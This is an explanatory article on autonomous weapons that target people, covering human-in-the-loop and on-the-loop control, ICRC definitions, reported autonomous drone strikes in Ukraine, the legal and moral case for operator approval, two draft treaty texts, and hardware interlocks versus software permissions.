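# Autonomous weapons that target people: operator control, hardware interlocks and the dispute over anticipatory force

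## How a weapon can select and attack a person, and where a human can intervene

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and few people object to that. The dispute is about anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to attack people directly.

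One camp wants every weapon that targets people to stay semi-autonomous, meaning that it may find and follow a person by itself but may attack only people whom a human operator has selected. The other camp holds that humans can exercise judgement earlier, when commanders set the kinds of target, the area and the duration (the "wider loop"). States have argued about this in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Anews reported that in November 2026 they gave their expert group another two years.

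### A sentry gun beside a road

A gun on a tower beside a road to an army base might have a camera, a heat sensor, a computer and a motorised mount. Guns of roughly this kind exist. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, notes them at borders and perimeters.

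Before anyone switches the gun on, people define what it may attack, such as a person on foot inside the perimeter fence at night. Once the gun is running, detection means only that its sensors have registered something warm that moves. Software then classifies the shape by comparing it with stored categories, and returns "person" rather than "dog" or "truck", with some degree of confidence. If three people are walking on the road, the gun also has to select one of them and keep the barrel on him. Approval, the decision to use force on this man now, comes next, followed by the shot. Someone may have a chance to abort between selection and the shot, and again between bursts.

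Lawyers and diplomats usually group these steps into two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. In 2019 the ICRC said that selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and that attacking includes any use of force, whether it destroys the target or only damages it. Some authors also count the defining step as a critical function. People do the defining in every version of the gun, so anyone who counts it can claim that a human controls a critical function even when the machine does everything afterwards.

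In the semi-autonomous version, the gun detects, classifies and tracks a possible target, then raises an alarm. An operator looks at the picture and decides whether to authorise the shot. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that the gun attacks nothing until a person approves that attack. The ICRC found that the sentry guns in service in 2019 worked this way, although manufacturers had also offered versions that could attack by themselves. It is probably clearer to say that the gun proposes a target and the operator selects it, but the ICRC described these guns as selecting human targets autonomously and then waiting for authorisation.

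The same gun can be set to fire by itself unless a supervising person stops it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". If the operator dozes off, the gun will fire without anyone having checked the shot, whereas in semi-autonomous mode it would not fire. According to the ICRC, this kind of supervision requires the operator to have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, either a permanent communication link or physical controls. If the gun fires two seconds after it selects a target, the operator has two seconds to notice, understand and act.

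If a weapon has no supervisor, or loses its link to one, the last human act is activating it. People often call this "out of the loop". Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out that in, on and out of the loop are not agreed legal classes, and that the degree of human control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can intervene before the attack. Supervised and unsupervised guns both count as autonomous weapons because neither needs a human to act between activation and firing.

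| Step | Semi-autonomous (in the loop) | Supervised autonomous (on the loop) | Unsupervised autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define permitted targets | People, beforehand | People, beforehand | People, beforehand |
| Detect, classify, track | Gun | Gun | Gun |
| Select this person | Gun nominates, operator decides | Gun | Gun |
| Approve the attack | Operator, every time | Nobody; no objection is enough | Nobody after activation |
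| Fire | Gun, after the operator's act | Gun | Gun |
| Abort | Operator refuses or stops the gun | Operator, given time and a working control | Nobody, unless a built-in fail-safe stops it |

All three columns can describe the same hardware. The ICRC warned in 2019 that a remote-controlled weapon could become an autonomous one through a software upgrade alone.

### The Red Cross definition and the target profile

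The most often cited definition of autonomous weapons comes from the ICRC, which restated it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper it first issued in October 2025 and has since updated. It defines them as weapons that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention. After a human activates the weapon, information from its surroundings, matched against a target profile, triggers the force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons uses almost identical wording.

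A target profile is the generalised pattern of sensor data that triggers an attack. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The profile might be the radar signature of a particular type of warship, or the shape and infrared glow of a particular type of armoured vehicle. If the weapon relies on machine learning, developers train the software on thousands of images until it recognises a category. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck" and "person" as typical categories.

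A target profile describes a type of target, such as "person on foot, inside the fence, at night", rather than a particular individual. The ICRC therefore stresses that users of an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. In the ICRC's view, each attack begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a human can judge whether the attack is lawful. It concludes that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its operation. The ICRC acknowledges that others define the start of an "attack" differently.

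The ICRC's definition covers only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, so even a crude device with a single sensor can qualify. It excludes a sophisticated drone that navigates by itself but waits for a pilot to choose its target. It also excludes decision support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person but do not apply force themselves. In practice, such systems may influence who is killed as much as a gun's classifier does, even though a person gives the final approval.

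Locking on to a target that someone has already chosen also falls outside the definition, though only narrowly. In Ukraine both sides routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains. An operator finds and designates a target through the drone's camera, and software then flies the last seconds of the attack, so the drone holds its course even if jamming cuts the radio link. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle that a person had picked, from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The same drone, with the same camera and computer, would be an autonomous weapon if it were sent to look for any vehicle that matched a category, and an observer on the ground could not tell the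 two uses apart.

### What armed forces use now

Armed forces currently use autonomous weapons more narrowly than the definition allows. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Typical examples are the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from incoming missiles and the active protection systems that intercept projectiles aimed at a tank.

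The best count of weapons with autonomy in targeting is an old one, from Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). By the ICRC's reading of their data, 154 existing systems had autonomy in some part of targeting, 49 of these met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the decision to attack to an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the autonomous weapons were mostly defensive, and that armed forces meant them to fire by themselves only when an attack left humans too little time to respond. The only offensive type they knew of was the loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Humans set its flying time, area and category of target beforehand.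 Boulanin and Verbruggen also noted that automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s, got much worse in cluttered surroundings or bad weather. A person on a road among other people is harder to recognise than a missile over open sea.

Landmines are an exception to this restraint. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and they fit that description because someone lays the mine and leaves, and weight or proximity sets it off later. An anti-personnel mine has the simplest possible target profile, and nobody supervises it. In 2019 the ICRC used it to distinguish a weapon's reliability from the predictability of its consequences, which people often confuse. A mine can be highly reliable and its mechanism perfectly predictable, in that it always explodes under a certain weight, but the consequences of laying it are unpredictable because nobody knows who will step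 on it, or when. Armies used mines with far fewer constraints than they now place on ship defences, and the harm to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997. The common claim that autonomous weapons do not yet attack people is therefore true only if mines are excluded.

### What is known about autonomous attacks on people

In 2019 the ICRC stated that, apart from mines, no autonomous weapon in use attacked human targets without human authorisation. Its newer paper still describes current practice as directed at objects rather than people. Reports from Ukraine cast doubt on that description, though they vary widely in reliability.

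The most direct claim that autonomous drones have killed people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, who described a Ukrainian test in about mid-2024. New Scientist published his claim on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). In the fullest retelling, the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), ten drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which took about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they searched a set area for targets and attacked whatever they found. The operators had no link to the drones and no video. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and, by Kokhanovskyy's account, found a few dead soldiers and a truck.

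That would be a fully autonomous attack on people, with no chance to abort. But Kokhanovskyy was not at the test and did not name the unit that ran it. No recording of the attack exists, and the defence ministry did not answer questions about it. Observers inferred the deaths from what they later saw through the piloted drones, on a stretch of front where soldiers were dying from many causes. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* nonetheless treats the casualties as confirmed, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) writes "if confirmed", which seems the better reading. Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off and said the technology had gone no further because the ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

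The evidence for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is much stronger, because it rests on wreckage and code rather than on one man's recollection. Hindustan Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, three of whom died of their injuries. Investigators found a small commercial computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, inside two of the drones. It was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified what the drone had been trained to attack. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026)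 attributes the finding to Ukraine's military and its investigators, so it comes from one party to the war.

Based on what the investigators found in the code, the drone was most likely looking for propane tanks. If so, an autonomous weapon killed three civilians while attacking an object, which it missed. That would be a grave failure, but the weapon would not have selected a person as its target, and a ban limited to anti-personnel weapons might not have covered it. Much of the coverage did not distinguish between killing people and targeting them. Ukraine has also run autonomous attacks on objects. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* mentions tests against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, which a former Ukrainian defence minister said had killed no civilians.

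A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but Главком notes that nobody confirmed any deaths.

In August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) also cites experts who think the world has already crossed that line. One of them, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins, says this happened with the 2024 test. He may be right, but his date relies on the weakest evidence. As late as April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had found that systems which find, select and attack targets by themselves did not exist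 on Ukraine's battlefield. A researcher at the center later called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians under fully autonomous targeting.

There is good evidence that autonomous weapons now search for objects to attack in places where people live. One plausible but unverified account describes drones that searched for soldiers to attack. Other cases may have gone unreported, since public information often does not show how far a human took part in an attack.

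Three separate questions bear on what the gun beside the road should be allowed to do. May a machine select people as targets? Must the weapon be built so that it physically cannot fire until an operator acts, or is an order to wait for approval enough? And may force rest on a prediction of what someone will do, rather than on something hostile he has been seen to do? Answering one does not answer the others. For example, an operator might press the button for a gun that has singled out a man only because software expects him to plant a bomb, while a gun with no operator might fire only at people who are already shooting.

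## The case that weapons aimed at people must wait for an operator

Those who want an operator to approve every attack on a person usually call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wants states to prohibit these weapons altogether, and repeated the request in a working paper for the August and September session of the CCW expert group (ICRC 2026). Human Rights Watch helped to found Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 civil society organisations, and its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out the treaty that both want. The treaty would impose a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, ban autonomous weapons that work without such control or that target people, and regulate the rest to keep them under control. Article 36, the British organisation that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, argued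 for a ban on targeting people in its 2019 policy note *Targeting people*.

Such a ban would still allow the semi-autonomous version of the sentry gun, so in practice it would have nearly the same effect as requiring an operator's approval. The campaigners support the ban with a legal argument about people whose status changes and moral arguments about dignity, accountability and discrimination. These arguments differ in strength and, less obviously, in what they would justify prohibiting.

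### A fighter who surrenders after activation

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, allows attacks on fighters. It forbids attacks on civilians, except while a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, and it forbids attacks on anyone who is out of the fight because he is surrendering or because wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left him defenceless. From these rules the ICRC builds an argument with roughly these steps:

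1. Humans have to determine whether an attack is lawful, in the circumstances of that attack, and cannot hand the judgement over to a machine.
2. With an autonomous weapon, the user must make that judgement at activation, for every strike the weapon might make, and must allow for any change that he could reasonably foresee.
3. A person's protection can change between activation and strike, sometimes within seconds.
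4. The weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile, and a fixed profile cannot reliably track such changes, because the signs of them depend on context.
5. The user therefore cannot judge in advance every strike on a person.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it concludes that states should ban them.

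Suppose the commander of the base sets the gun to autonomous mode from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. She knows that an enemy unit is nearby and that villagers have stayed away from the fence for weeks. On that information, a strike on a person inside the fence looks lawful. At 1:40 a.m. a fighter climbs through the fence with a rifle, and at that moment her soldiers could lawfully shoot him. Then he notices the tower, puts the rifle on the ground and raises his hands. The law now protects him. But the gun's target profile contains only a warm, upright body inside the fence. Its sensors still detect one, so it fires. The commander was right about the enemy unit and the villagers, but she made her judgement more than three and a half hours before the fighter surrendered.

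A more detailed profile is of limited help. Engineers could add "holding a rifle", but the ICRC points out that a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. There is also no agreed signal of surrender that engineers could program the gun to recognise. The United States and Canada, among others, take a white flag to mean a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it to mean surrender. Wounded people may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's line to seek medical care.

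In the semi-autonomous version, an alarm sounds at twenty to two and an operator looks at the picture. He can see the raised hands and leave the man alone. He may also get it wrong, but somebody has at least judged this man at this moment, which is the requirement being argued for.

The ICRC's example of a civilian gives weaker support to the case for an operator. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, whereas one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he is doing so. No sensor can tell these two thieves apart, and an operator with a night camera probably cannot either. But the operator can be unsure, and can then hold fire or call someone. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A programmer can give the gun a confidence threshold, but the threshold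 applies only to how well the image fits "person", and the doubt here is about why the man is there.

The problem becomes worse with large numbers of weapons. The ICRC thinks an army that released swarms unable to recognise surrender or injury might, depending on the circumstances, violate the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

The second step relies on the ICRC's contested view that an attack begins at activation. The ICRC supports that view with the CCW's rules on mines, under which several duties that normally apply to attacks apply when someone lays the mine. The conclusion also goes further than the steps do, because a significant risk of violations does not make every use unlawful. The ICRC does not claim otherwise. It asks for a new treaty, and argues that states have often weighed a weapon's military usefulness against its danger and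 restricted it even though the general rules did not absolutely prohibit it.

One part of the legal case rests on existing law. IHL obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, where "feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including military considerations. The ICRC thinks this may already require an attacker to choose a weapon that lets a human intervene before the strike, when doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. The sentry gun exists in both autonomous and operator-controlled versions, so an army that ran it in autonomous mode near civilians would have to explain why it could not wait for an operator. This argument would do little for the surrendering fighter, since the duty mainly concerns civilians.

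### Shells do not recognise surrender either

Artillery shells and most missiles cannot recognise surrender, yet armies use them lawfully. If a shell kills a man who raised his hands while it was in the air, nobody calls the gunner a criminal. Why should the sentry gun have to meet a higher standard?

The ICRC replies that the gunner chose to apply force to a specific target at a specific time and place. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses none of these, and so faces difficulties that, the ICRC says, do not exist "or do not exist to the same degree" with other weapons. The gunner's judgement is out of date by the shell's time of flight, whereas the commander's was out of date by more than three and a half hours, and she had never seen the man.

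Some missiles fall between these cases. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss "fire-and-forget" missiles, which need no guidance after launch. Most of them lock on to a target that an operator has already picked, so a human is fully in control. Amoroso and Tamburrini say the same of a salvo that an operator fires at a particular line of tanks, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They do not say it of a mode of the British Brimstone missile in which the operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile searches it for targets, though they admit that this case is borderline. The operator must have good reason to think that there are targets in the box, since the missile cannot loiter and would otherwise be wasted, but the missile still picks the target. They also report that an earlier Brimstone, which worked only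 in this way, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a human select the target by laser. This shows that one of the missile's main users was uneasy about it, even though it was designed to hit armoured vehicles, not people on foot. It does not show that the earlier missile was unlawful, since rules of engagement can be stricter than the law.

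The ICRC's reply is strong against a gun that runs all night, but weaker the shorter the time the gun is active. If an officer watches armed men in a trench through a drone's camera, then activates a weapon for thirty seconds in that trench only, she is in much the same position as the gunner. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that limits on space and time could be tight enough for a human to count as having made the targeting decision. A complete ban would therefore prohibit some uses that are probably no worse than shelling.

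A second objection is that the machines will improve. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a weapon within the law. Article 36 calls such proposals "imaginary techno-fixes" and argues that they treat legal interpretation as calculation. Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to read the context of human behaviour as well as people do. The Polish philosopher Zając, who opposes a general ban on autonomous weapons, thinks nobody can know whether they will. In *Beyond Deadlock* (2022), he finds it as irresponsible to say that the problem will never be solved as to say that it certainly will be.

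Zając seems to be right about this. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, quoted a researcher's 2011 remark that drones could not tell a sleeping dog from a bush, even at noon. Small computers on cheap drones can now tell people from trucks, which has weakened arguments based on poor machine vision. Arguments about intention have held up better, because a clearer picture of the thief would not show what he means to do with the rifles.

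An army could also try to remove the difficulty by clearing the area. It could fence the ground and put up warning signs, much as the law requires for minefields, and treat anyone inside as hostile. Article 36 objects that this gradually shifts the burden of proof from the attacker, who should have to establish that a person is a lawful target, to anyone in the zone, who has to show that he is not one. A shepherd who could not read the signs, or who came through a gap in the fence, would have to prove his innocence to a machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to approve each attack on people even in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present, because somebody has to check whether the enemy is wounded or surrendering.

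Where there is no armed conflict, as at many borders, the standard for using force is much higher. According to Human Rights Watch, human rights law allows police and guards to use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life or prevent serious injury. A person's presence inside a fence at night falls far short of that standard. A guard can shout a warning or talk the person down, which a gun cannot do effectively. Human Rights Watch adds that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine, which might then classify their fear as a threat. This argument does not depend on anyone's status changing, and it is the most straightforward part of the case.

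### Dignity and killing by pattern-matching

Many opponents would still object even if engineers solved all of this and the gun spared surrendering fighters as reliably as a good soldier would. Article 36 distinguishes the danger of targeting the wrong people from the moral problem of targeting people in the wrong way, and considers the second more fundamental.

On this view, a killing can be justified only if whoever decides on it has a reason to kill that particular person and understands what they are doing. If a weapon kills a man because he matches a profile written a month earlier, nobody has considered whether to kill him in particular. Article 36 also stresses that a human deciding on an attack may decide against it, even when the target is lawful. A soldier might let a frightened boy in uniform run away, for example. A commander who fixes the decision in advance gives up that choice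 for everyone who later matches the profile.

Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that a target profile reduces a person to data such as weight, heat or sound, which the campaign calls "digital dehumanization". Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the person targeted has nobody to appeal to. Someone who faces a soldier can at least hope that the soldier will recognise him as a fellow human being, but an autonomous gun rules this out in advance.

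But war already kills most of its victims without anyone looking at them, and the men in a shelled trench had nobody to appeal to either. If an autonomous gun killed fewer innocent people than tired and frightened soldiers do, it would also seem odd to reject it for the sake of dignity, since the people it saved would presumably rather be alive. Zając calls the campaigners' reading of human dignity controversial, and accuses those who would delay more modest arms control to protect it of callously disregarding results.

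Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police officers violate rights, sometimes egregiously. It replies that people can also uphold the rights of others, and can understand and face the consequences when they do not, and that no machine can do either. This explains how a human killer differs from a machine, but not why the difference should matter more than saving lives. In their 2017 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini address that question by proposing that duties and individual rights come first, and that consequences settle the matter only where no such duty or right is at stake. People who accept this order will reject the gun even if it saves lives, so it is hard to see what evidence could settle their disagreement with people who would decide by the number of lives saved.

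The comparison with shelling is a stronger objection, because supporters of the dignity argument must then say how much attention dignity requires. If someone must consider each individual, most artillery fire fails the test too. If someone need only choose which group of people to attack, a commander who limits the weapon to a narrow area and a short time may pass it. If dignity is the reason for having an operator, he must also look at the person targeted and be free to refuse to fire. Article 36 itself has warned, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recall, against counting it as human control when someone simply presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt.

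### Who answers for the death, and who is likelier to die

A court can try a soldier who shoots a surrendering man, but if an autonomous gun does it, there may be nobody who can be held responsible, a problem campaigners call the accountability gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the people a prosecutor might consider: the commander, those overseeing the gun, the manufacturer, the engineers and programmers, and the officials who reviewed the weapon. Each can say that they played a small part and could not have predicted what the gun would do. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and perhaps none of these people had any of them. Human Rights Watch adds that victims would also face legal obstacles if they sued the developers.

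The obvious remedy is for an officer to sign for the gun before activation and answer for whatever it does. Article 36 considers it morally unfair to hold a person responsible for something he could neither properly understand nor control. That seems right for a malfunction nobody could have foreseen, but less so for a commander who left the gun running all night. On the ICRC's view of the law, she had to be satisfied before she switched it on that every possible strike would be lawful, and if she knew the gun could not recognise surrender, a prosecutor might well call her reckless. A stricter reading of her duties at activation narrows the accountability gap, so the legal and accountability arguments are slightly in tension. Requiring an operator's approval also narrows the gap, because it ties a named person to a particular death, but an operator who relied on a recommendation he had no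 means of checking can still say that he could not properly understand or control what happened.

The discrimination argument is that some people are more likely than others to be killed by mistake. Human Rights Watch expects developers' biases to enter a weapon through its programming or training data, and examines the possible effects on people of colour, men and women, and people with disabilities. Article 36 points to "signature strikes", in which the operators of American drones attacked groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were. Critics of those strikes argued that the patterns left civilian men of military age with less protection than other civilians. Article 36 finds a profile especially hard to justify if it relies on something a person cannot easily change, such as sex, rather than something they can take off, such as a uniform badge.

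People are prejudiced too, and bias is easier to test for and correct in software than in a conscript. Article 36 nonetheless doubts that the users of such a weapon could justify treating some people differently from others, given military and corporate secrecy and the difficulty of explaining why an algorithm produced a particular result. Signature strikes are a more serious problem for this argument, because operators approved each one and the bias lay in the pattern that brought the men to their attention. Human Rights Watch has the same worry, writing that an operator may not understand a system well enough to correct its recommendations. The discrimination argument is therefore a good reason to restrict what may go into a target profile, but a weaker reason to think that an operator's approval is enough.

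### Why people and not tanks

These arguments may also apply to weapons aimed at objects, since a gun that shoots at vehicles can hit a school bus. Yet the ICRC would let armies use autonomous weapons against some objects, within limits on time, area and the number of strikes, away from civilians, and with a human supervising where feasible.

The ICRC treats some objects differently from people mainly because the status of those objects does not change. A tank or a warship is always a military target by its nature. A lorry may carry soldiers in the morning and fleeing families in the afternoon, so the ICRC would forbid autonomous attacks on lorries as well. Zając similarly argues that a soldier in uniform may gain protection at any point in a battle, whereas most military vehicles remain lawful targets even after the crew has surrendered or lost consciousness, and a warship surrenders in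 ways that a machine can recognise.

The ICRC can also point to precedent. States have banned blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets because of what they do to people, but have continued to develop lasers and explosives for use against equipment. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines likewise does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

Zając therefore proposes a moratorium on using autonomous weapons against people. It would run for several years at a time, and states could renew it or let it lapse depending on whether the technology could by then comply with the law. Autonomous weapons could still attack military equipment, or targets that a human commander had explicitly marked. He thinks armies would give up little, since most of the advantage of autonomy comes from destroying equipment, though he offers no figures for this. His support matters because he rejects much of the rest of the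 campaign's case, and his moratorium doesn't depend on any particular view of dignity.

Amoroso and Tamburrini do not use a single line between people and objects. They think that one rule for every weapon will be either too loose or too strict, and they adapt a scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
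- **L3:** software selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
- **L4:** software selects and attacks, while a supervising human can stop it.
- **L5:** software selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

L1 or L2 would be the rule for all weapons, though states could agree on written exceptions based on a weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it works. L3 would be enough for fixed military targets that humans had chosen while planning the operation, and it would be the minimum for attacks on people in places without civilians. L4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive weapons, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider L5 incompatible with human control. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or work in a swarm counts in favour of going back to L1 or L2.

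Under this model, the sentry gun might fail even with an operator. If three people are walking on the road and the gun selects one, aims at him and waits for the operator to approve or reject the shot, it is working at L3. That would be acceptable in an empty border strip, for which Amoroso and Tamburrini give South Korea's sentry guns as an example. On a road that civilians use, the default applies, and the gun would have to show the operator all three people and let him choose, because showing him one man in the crosshairs already suggests a target.

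The model also classes crewed vehicles with people on foot, whereas the ICRC classes a tank as an object. The two classifications follow from different arguments. A tank's legal status is stable, so the argument from changing status gives little reason to protect it. The argument from dignity still applies to the crew, who have as much dignity as anyone else and die because a shape matched a profile. Someone who relies mainly on dignity should probably want an operator to approve attacks on crewed tanks as well.

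Article 36 wants a ban on targeting people but warns against banning only that. In October 2019 a German army paper suggested that a ban on lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. Such a ban would not have covered weapons aimed at objects or weapons that only injure. Article 36 replied that many of its objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, and that people inside or near those objects die too. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people this way, apparently while it was looking for propane tanks.

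### Two draft treaties

*Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy* (Welsh, 2019) contains two short drafts of such a rule, written as a new protocol to the CCW. Sean Welsh, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, presents Draft A as his interpretation of what groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots want. Draft B follows the Dutch idea of control in the "wider loop". Both drafts count defining the targets as a critical function, alongside selecting and attacking them.

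| Clause | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Use of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air; not navigation or refuelling | Same |
| Records | Time-stamped logs that people can audit | Same |
| No human in any critical function | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Defining targets | Humans only; an officer must understand what the weapon will attack and be satisfied that it can comply with IHL | Same |
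| Attacking | An officer must confirm each attack with a "positive act" | No such requirement |
| Activation | By a human, after an officer takes responsibility for the weapon's configuration and condition | Same |
| Exemptions | Anti-tank and anti-ship mines; fire-and-forget acoustic torpedoes and anti-radiation missiles; close-in weapons that must act too fast for human control, if an officer can abort | None |

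The dispute is entirely about the row on attacking. Under Draft A, an officer would have to confirm each shot from the sentry gun. Under Draft B, a commander who was satisfied that the gun could comply with IHL could define the target as a person inside the fence, take responsibility, switch the gun on and leave it unsupervised. Both drafts prohibit weapons that define their own targets, but Welsh knew of no such weapons. He designed Draft B to ban nothing already in service because he thought such a text had a better chance of consensus.

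Draft A covers more than weapons aimed at people. It would require an officer to confirm every attack by an autonomous drone that hunted tanks, which is stricter than what the ICRC asks for. But its exemptions depend on the type of weapon, regardless of the target. Welsh had ship defences against missiles in mind when he exempted close-in weapons, but the clause does not limit them to shooting at missiles. An army could argue that a sentry gun facing a sudden rush of attackers is a close-in weapon that must act too fast for human control, and then let it fire at people unless an officer intervened. The treaty that Human Rights Watch described in 2025 would close this gap by prohibiting all autonomous weapons that target people, so it would be unfair to judge the campaign by Welsh's wording.

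Draft A also leaves open what counts as a "positive act". The officer might turn a key that closes the firing circuit, or tap a box on a screen while software does the rest. Either would satisfy the text, but a software update could let the second gun fire without an officer.

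## What a hardware interlock can and cannot guarantee

A hardware interlock is a physical barrier, separate from the targeting software, that prevents a weapon from firing until a stated condition is met. On a weapon that must stay semi-autonomous, that condition is an act by the operator. An officer's key, for example, can stop a gun from firing by itself, provided that no software on the gun has another way to complete the firing circuit.

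The switches in a microwave oven's door are a hardware interlock. They cut the power when someone opens the door, whatever the oven's software is doing. A software fault might overcook the food, but it cannot keep the oven heating while someone reaches inside.

For the sentry gun beside the road, the same idea means leaving a break in the path between the targeting computer and the firing mechanism. The computer can detect a man, follow him, aim the barrel and send a command to fire, but only the operator can complete the path and let the gun fire. An operator at the foot of the tower can do this with a switch on its own wire. If he is two kilometres away, his approval has to arrive as a coded message, and a small device separate from the targeting computer has to check it. The targeting computer must not hold the secret needed to compose that message, or one fault could produce both the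 command to fire and the approval.

The operator's console can also make an interlock depend on software. Puscas (2022) explains in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that an interface combines hardware and software and may include buttons, dashboards or touchscreens. A tap on a touchscreen becomes an approval only after software has interpreted it. If the same software also picks out the targets, the interlock is less separate from targeting than it looks.

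### Permissions, stop buttons and ethical governors

A weapon can count as semi-autonomous without a hardware interlock. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. An armed force can implement that intention through software or just an order. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only as a matter of doctrine and policy. One of its examples is Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack.

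A software permission is a check in the weapon's program that lets it fire only if the operator has approved. In normal operation this works as well as a hardware interlock, but unlike an interlock, it can fail when the program contains a mistake, an update changes it, or somebody alters a setting. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in software.

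A stop button is the control for a supervised gun, which fires unless someone stops it. Civilian industry often relies on stop buttons, and the ICRC found that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require either that a human can deactivate the machine or that it fails safely. But stopping a robot arm early usually prevents the injury, while stopping a gun after its first burst can only prevent further shots. A gun can have both an interlock and a stop button, and probably should, because an operator who has approved a shot may change his mind.

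Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon. Arkin developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the 2000s with funding from the US Army, and named it after the device that limited the speed of James Watt's steam engines. The governor checks each proposed attack against rules that programmers have derived from the law of war and the mission's orders. Some rules forbid force, for example near a hospital, and others require it, for example against a type of target named in the orders. The governor allows an attack only if at least one rule requires it and none forbids it. It also estimates whether the likely harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain.

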